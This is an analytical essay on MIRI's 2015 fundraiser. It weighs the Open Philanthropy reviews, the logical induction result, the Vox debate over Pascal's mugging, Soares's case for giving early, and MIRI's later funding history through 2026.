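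Soares's main defence was that the reviewers had judged two papers separately, when the interesting part was how they fitted together. One gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims in a way consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 100%. The other gave a method for learning from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. The simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible, and Soares said that trying to reconcile them had led to logical induction.

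Commenting on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post, a critic called Gregory asked why MIRI had not sent its most impressive papers. Soares answered that there had been a misunderstanding about what the reviews were for, and that Open Philanthropy had left out a stronger paper because the paper didn't meet its other criteria. He also blamed himself for explaining MIRI's reasoning badly to Dewey. Gregory replied that if Dewey could spend over a hundred hours on the work and remain unconvinced, blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

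Gregory was right that this was a poor position for a charity that relied on public donations. If experts needed months of conversation to see the value of the work, ordinary donors could not realistically check it. In October 2016, someone with only college-level math asked MIRI (2016) how to evaluate it. Bensinger suggested looking for "lots of separate lines of indirect evidence". This time his list included evidence against MIRI, such as the poor reviews and the lack of public endorsements from leading decision theorists.

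### Logical induction

In 2015, Bensinger also proposed a more direct measure of success, in which large-scale progress would mean moving important, neglected problems from Class 2 (unsolved even in principle) to Class 1 (unsolved only in practice). MIRI had already published its list of problems, so it could not choose one afterwards to suit its results. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) listed logical uncertainty, the problem of reasoning well about mathematical facts one has not had time to work out.

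Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rest of mathematics, so the theory requires anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be just as certain of the digit. If the digit isn't a 7, they must give the claim that it is a probability of zero. A sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would instead give the claim a probability of about 10%.

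*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to make sense of the 10%, using a method that works like a stock market. MIRI had recruited the lead author, Scott Garrabrant, during the 2015 fundraiser.

1. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share, and the price is its probability. A price of 10 cents means 10%.
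2. A slow, reliable process proves theorems and adds them to a growing list. On day *n*, for instance, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.
3. Traders look at the prices so far and buy or sell at the current ones. An efficient trader is a program whose daily thinking time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
4. The traders' holdings are worth different amounts depending on which statements are true. Suppose a trader buys three shares of A at 40 cents and sells two shares of B at 30 cents, for a net cost of 60 cents. If A is true and B is false, the trader ends up $2.40 ahead. If A is false and B is true, the trader ends up $2.60 behind. Once the list includes a proof that A implies B, the first case is impossible, and the most the trader can gain is 40 cents.
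5. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never go beyond some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

This rule alone forces the reasoner to learn. If the reasoner kept pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for ever larger *n*, a trader could keep selling those shares. The trader would pay out a dollar about one time in ten and make roughly 20 cents a share on average. By keeping its bets small and waiting for old ones to settle, it could limit its risk and still profit forever. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits, in which case traders would use that instead.

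Prices must also settle down. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that if a price swung back and forth forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

Showing that such prices exist is the hard part, because the prices depend on the traders and the traders respond to the prices. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Everyone should then buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one "supertrader" and looks for prices at which the supertrader cannot profit.

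### Did it meet MIRI's own measure?

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power very inefficiently and has no way to select the questions worth working on. Its guarantees are mostly about its eventual behavior, with poor limits on how long that takes. Someone could replace its prices with nonsense for the first billion days and it would still meet the definition, so an engineer can't rely on it for a good probability by a deadline.

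None of this counts against it under Bensinger's measure. Shannon's perfect chess player was also useless on any real computer, and Soares had told the reviewers that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms".

The comparison with chess is imperfect because everyone agrees on what it means to win at chess, while Garrabrant and colleagues admit that it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution to logical uncertainty. They collected seventeen properties that a good reasoner might have. They designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, which are two of the seventeen, and proved that ten more followed. The best evidence that they found the right definition is that so many properties follow from those two. Of the remaining five, the algorithm lacks three, including efficiency, and it is unclear whether it has the other two.

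MIRI therefore moved most of one problem from Class 2 to Class 1 about a year after Bensinger proposed the measure. Soares gave the result more credit, telling people who put questions to MIRI that it was serious progress on two or three of the five big problems he had named in 2015. But under Bensinger's measure the problems also had to be important, and a proof can't establish that. Dewey, who had seen the result before almost anyone else, still doubted in 2017 that this kind of theory would apply to real AI systems.

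The result is still valued in its small field. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty.

### The second grant

Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but in October 2017 it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives the main reason as a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

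This was much closer to what Fritz had asked for, but it was one anonymous opinion. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that the research was valuable after considering all its advisers' views. It had become more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in the field by 2017. In 2016 it had made few, and it had worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. This had little to do with MIRI's work, so a donor who judged that work by the size of the grant would have overestimated how much Open Philanthropy's opinion had improved.

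In 2016 Gregory bet another effective altruist, Carl Shulman, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. It was more favourable, so Gregory lost, and Shulman chose to give the money to MIRI.

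## Why should an effective altruist give to MIRI, and why in 2015?

A donor who trusted MIRI's researchers could still have preferred to buy malaria nets, or to keep the money for a few years. Rob Bensinger addressed the preference for malaria nets in *AI and Effective Altruism*, posted on 28 August 2015, a few hours before the Oxford session of EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference. Soares had addressed the question of waiting in July.

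With three days of the fundraiser left, Bensinger explained that MIRI chose its work by the movement's usual criteria of importance, tractability and neglectedness. His main claim was that MIRI thought misaligned AI would very likely cause a catastrophe if AI research stayed on its current course, but that this was much less likely if the field worked on alignment alongside making AI more capable. If MIRI had thought the danger improbable, it would have favoured other urgent projects. Bensinger expected effective altruists who strongly disagreed about where AI was heading to work on something else, and he didn't think they should give to MIRI "just in case".

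### The Vox article

Bensinger was partly answering the journalist Dylan Matthews, who attended EA Global at Google's Mountain View campus at the start of August and described the weekend in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (Vox, 2015).

He credited effective altruism with having already saved lives, GiveWell with pushing philanthropy towards evidence, and effective altruists with foresight about factory farming. But he found the movement very white, very male and full of tech workers, and thought it was drifting from global poverty towards computer science. He suspected that computer science majors had convinced each other that computer science was the best way to save the world. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

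That remark relies on Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10^52 human lives if people learn to travel between solar systems and to run minds on computers. Multiplied by a number that large, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than anything a charity can do for people alive today. When Matthews raised doubts, attendees commonly answered that even a very small chance of reducing the risk would be enough.

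Matthews replied that this logic could justify almost anything. In a passage that Ball (2021) reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, he imagined a wizard who asks for $10 to cast a spell that will prevent human extinction. The wizard is almost certainly lying, but with enough future lives at stake, paying him still has the higher expected value. Philosophers call it Pascal's mugging when a tiny chance of an enormous benefit leads someone to act.

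Matthews also objected that people were making up the probabilities. A $1,000 gift to MIRI might cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 10^-17, which would save an expected 10^35 lives. Or the reduction might be dozens of orders of magnitude smaller, and the gift would save practically nobody. He didn't believe anyone understood AI well enough to tell which.

### What his critics answered

In their reply, *Effective altruism is a big tent*, Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism conceded that nobody could defend dismissing the suffering of poor people, and added that people who focused on AI were a minority in the movement. Wiblin (2015) answered the charge of self-interest in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* by noting that the first people to worry about AI were more often mathematicians, philosophers or interdisciplinary researchers than CS majors.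 That answer doesn't help MIRI much, since its research was mathematics.

Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) argues that Matthews's lower figure for a gift to MIRI is too small to be a serious estimate. Alexander imagines a researcher who has just won the lottery twice and is about to switch on a dangerous AI, but is carried off by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists, while the presidential election ends in a tie between Trump and Sanders. He puts the chance of all this at about 10^-65 and, by his count, Matthews's figure is ten times smaller.

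Alexander was right about the absurd number, but ruling it out still leaves a probability of 10^-17. A gift with that chance of success appeals only to someone who multiplies that chance by something like 10^52, and MIRI rejected that reasoning. Bensinger pointed out that MIRI's own researchers had coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for a mistake. He quoted Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2013 that if something has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be something more probable to worry about instead.

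This didn't refute Matthews, because he had reported what people at the conference told him and hadn't accused MIRI of the mistake. A commenter who had also been there and heard the same arguments made this point under Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015).

A better reply distinguished one person's small chance of success from a small chance for everyone together. Carey borrowed an example from Wiblin, who put the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People may think volunteering is a poor use of time, but they don't call it Pascal's mugging.

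On a panel at EA Global, Bostrom rated people's chance of making a difference to AI risk as "low", and Matthews and others seem to have concluded that he thought the whole cause speculative. When Bensinger asked him about it afterwards, Bostrom said he had meant the chance that any one person in the audience would save the world. He too compared the work to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

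Bensinger compared MIRI's research to a payment into a college fund. Putting $100 aside is unlikely to transform a child's prospects, but it can still be a wise investment because it adds to the other payments. He argued that MIRI's research was similarly early progress that other groups could build on.

### The chance that one gift helps

These replies involve three quantities: the chance of catastrophe, how much a whole field of researchers could reduce it, and how much one gift to MIRI would contribute to that reduction. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the quantities combine.

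| Invented figure | Donor A | Donor B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if nobody works on alignment | 30% | 90% |
| Reduction if the field spends $10 billion | 10 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
| Value of a dollar given to MIRI, compared with the field's average dollar | The same | One thousandth |
| Reduction from a $1,000 gift to MIRI | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 33 billion |
| Expected lives saved among 7 billion people | 70 | 0.2 |

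For Donor A, $1,000 is one ten-millionth of the field's spending, so it buys one ten-millionth of the 10-point reduction. This is tiny, but it isn't Pascal's mugging, because the field as a whole has a good chance of helping and the gift looks worthwhile even if Donor A counts only people already alive.

Donor B thinks AI is three times as dangerous as Donor A does, but has about 1/300 as much reason to give to MIRI. Even certainty of catastrophe would raise Donor A's result only about threefold, while doubts about MIRI's work can shrink it without limit. Showing that catastrophe is likely therefore can't settle the question for someone like Fritz, who accepted the danger but wondered whether MIRI were the right people to deal with it.

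Most of Bensinger's post was about the first two quantities. His college fund analogy bears on the third, but it assumes that each theorem counts towards safe AI as each dollar saved counts towards the fees. A sceptic would reply that a theorem counts only if somebody later needs it. Open Philanthropy's reviewers soon raised this same doubt about MIRI's papers.

The same gap appeared in the comments under Carey's reply, where one reader wanted evidence that people had a credible chance of changing the outcome. Carey called this question "harder" than the others. He listed some theoretical discoveries by MIRI, the Future of Life Institute's success with rich donors and AI experts, Bostrom's book, and meetings with the British and German governments, but admitted that none of these yet showed the path to friendly AI. He thought a young, fast-growing field still had a reasonable chance of finding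 one. Another reader called this gap the main reason not to put AI safety ahead of every other cause.

Matthews has since changed his mind about AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he called it "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He had given too much weight to the silence of mainstream institutions, which were worse at prediction than he had assumed. He now works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

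His retraction is narrow. He wrote that his error was dismissing the possibility that AI would matter enormously, not failing to adopt anyone's exact view of its dangers. He credited Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, whom he had met at the conference, with the most impressive later work. He praised Olah and Askell for work connected with Anthropic and Shlegeris for founding Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He now agrees with MIRI that AI was worth worrying about, but he did not say that donors should have given to MIRI.

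The second quantity could even be negative. Matthews worried in 2015 that research meant to make AI safe might bring the catastrophe closer. The blogger henryaj argued in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that something like this happened. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent the training method that turns language models into useful assistants, and Amodei pushed OpenAI to build much larger models. Henryaj acknowledged that other people might have done the same a little later. The argument gives donors a reason to ask what kind of safety research they are paying for, and it applies less to MIRI's abstract mathematics than to most safety research.

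### Ten million dollars now or twenty later

In MIRI's *Why Now Matters*, posted on 20 July 2015, Soares argued that donors who wanted to help MIRI shouldn't wait. He said he would "very likely" take $10 million that day over $20 million in five years.

This implies a steep discount on later money. For $10 million to grow into $20 million in five years, the yearly rate *r* must satisfy (1 + *r*)^5 = 2, so *r* is about 14.9%. Since Soares preferred the $10 million, his discount rate was at least that high. A donor who invested $10 million at 7% a year would have had about $14 million to give in 2020, so on his view the donor should have given at once.

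The first of Soares's two reasons was that very big funders might soon enter the field. The US National Science Foundation looked as if it might start funding AI safety research, and Stuart Russell had already received some money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Soares acknowledged that the money might never come, or might go to the wrong places, as he thought had happened with nanotechnology. But he would bet that funding would be much easier to find in five years.

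His second reason was that early growth would have more influence. AI researchers were starting to take the long-term effects of their work seriously but had not agreed on how to study them, so a few people could still affect the field's direction. Soares feared that the interest Musk and Bostrom had stirred up would all go to short-term projects, such as safer drones and driverless cars. If MIRI began to expand in 2018 instead of 2015, it might miss several big opportunities.

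The second reason matters more than it first appears. If large funders were about to arrive anyway, small donors who held back in 2015 would have delayed MIRI's growth by only a few years, which would be harmful only if those years were unusually important.

### Did MIRI need the money?

Soares posted the same argument on LessWrong as *MIRI Fundraiser: Why now matters* (2015), where one reader asked, "Aren't you getting a significant chunk of that Elon Musk money?" By then the Future of Life Institute had distributed $7 million, mostly from Musk, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *July Open Thread*.

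MIRI received a small share, $250,000 over three years for its main research programme and $49,320 for AI Impacts, a separate project. It was also collaborating with other researchers on two grants. The main grant came to about $83,000 a year, less than 5% of what MIRI planned to spend annually by the end of 2015. That grant, recent large donations and the last of the money from selling the Singularity Summit together allowed MIRI to expand to five researchers and keep a year's runway. The funding gap, the difference between the money MIRI had and what it could put to good use, was the cost of growing from five researchers towards ten and beyond.

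The same reader wondered whether that counted as a need, since MIRI had enough money to run and to grow, but not enough "to grow even faster". MIRI replied that Soares hadn't used the word "need", but that the summary was otherwise right. This frank answer meant that a donor had to value faster growth, because MIRI was not in danger of closing.

Another reader had given $50 the year before and $100 the previous week, and was considering a larger gift. This reader couldn't judge MIRI's work and wanted to wait until mainstream AI researchers were more involved with it, but feared that donations would do less good by then. At Soares's minimum rate of 14.9%, holding a gift back for the thirteen months before Open Philanthropy's review would have reduced its value by roughly 14%. That loss seems worth accepting for an expert opinion, especially since the opinion turned out to be mostly unfavourable.

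### Where the money came from

Money did become easier to find, though not immediately. MIRI's single fundraiser in 2016 raised $589,316, about $160,000 short of its target. MIRI's best guess, in *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year. Gifts in November and December made up the difference, but MIRI still described itself as "fairly funding-constrained". *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) reported that the next year's drive had passed its third and final target.

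These were some of the largest sums that MIRI raised or received over the decade, with the 2016 fundraiser for comparison:

| Year | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Fundraiser, with a target of $750,000 | $589,316 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, over three years | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy, over two years | $2.65 million |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy, over two years | $7.7 million |
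| 2021 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15.6 million |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | $4.4 million |
| 2025 | Fundraiser, with a target of $6 million | $3.4 million |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million |
| 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2.9 million |

The 2020 grant arrived four years and nine months after Soares made his forecast, and was about twelve times the size of the whole 2015 drive. MIRI (2020) expected this grant and the rest of the 2019 grant to cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years. MIRI spent around $1 million a year before the 2015 drive and between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. It ran no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025.

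Soares did not foresee where MIRI's money would come from. He had named two government agencies, but the large gifts came from Open Philanthropy and from people who had made fortunes in technology and cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reported that the biggest donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each of the next four years, and the remaining $5.6 million only from 2025.

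By the end of 2025, MIRI had turned to communication and policy, and it didn't know how many of its old funders would follow. Its December fundraiser reached 57% of the target, with $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker. The fund's contribution was a genuine match, since it would pay only if other donors gave. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (June 2026) reports the gifts from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

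Other safety groups have also attracted large sums. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, more than fifty times what MIRI raised in the summer of 2015. The next wave of funding depends on AI companies going public, so safety groups may soon rely for money on the success of the companies they are supposed to check.

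### Was early money worth more?

Soares's other claim is harder to test, because we can't know what would have happened if the money had arrived at the end of those five years. Logical induction is the best evidence in his favour, because Garrabrant joined MIRI after the 2015 drive and his result helped win a 2017 grant about six times the drive's total. However, MIRI could already afford another researcher before the drive, so it might well have hired him anyway.

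MIRI also hired too slowly to spend money quickly. At the $1,825,000 a year it planned to spend after the drive, $10 million would have lasted about five and a half years. Unless MIRI had grown much faster than it did, it would still have been spending the early $10 million when the later $20 million arrived.

Soares may still have been right that early money would be worth twice as much per dollar as later money, but for a less happy reason. MIRI's spending peaked in 2020, when its team was largest, and that year he reported that the main project of its newer research programme had largely failed. If the later money achieved little, the early money could have been worth twice as much per dollar without achieving much itself.

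A donor who waited until 2025 to give would have funded different work, on public warnings and a proposed international agreement. MIRI made a similar case for urgency in its December 2025 appeal, writing that "the next few years may be an especially important window of opportunity".
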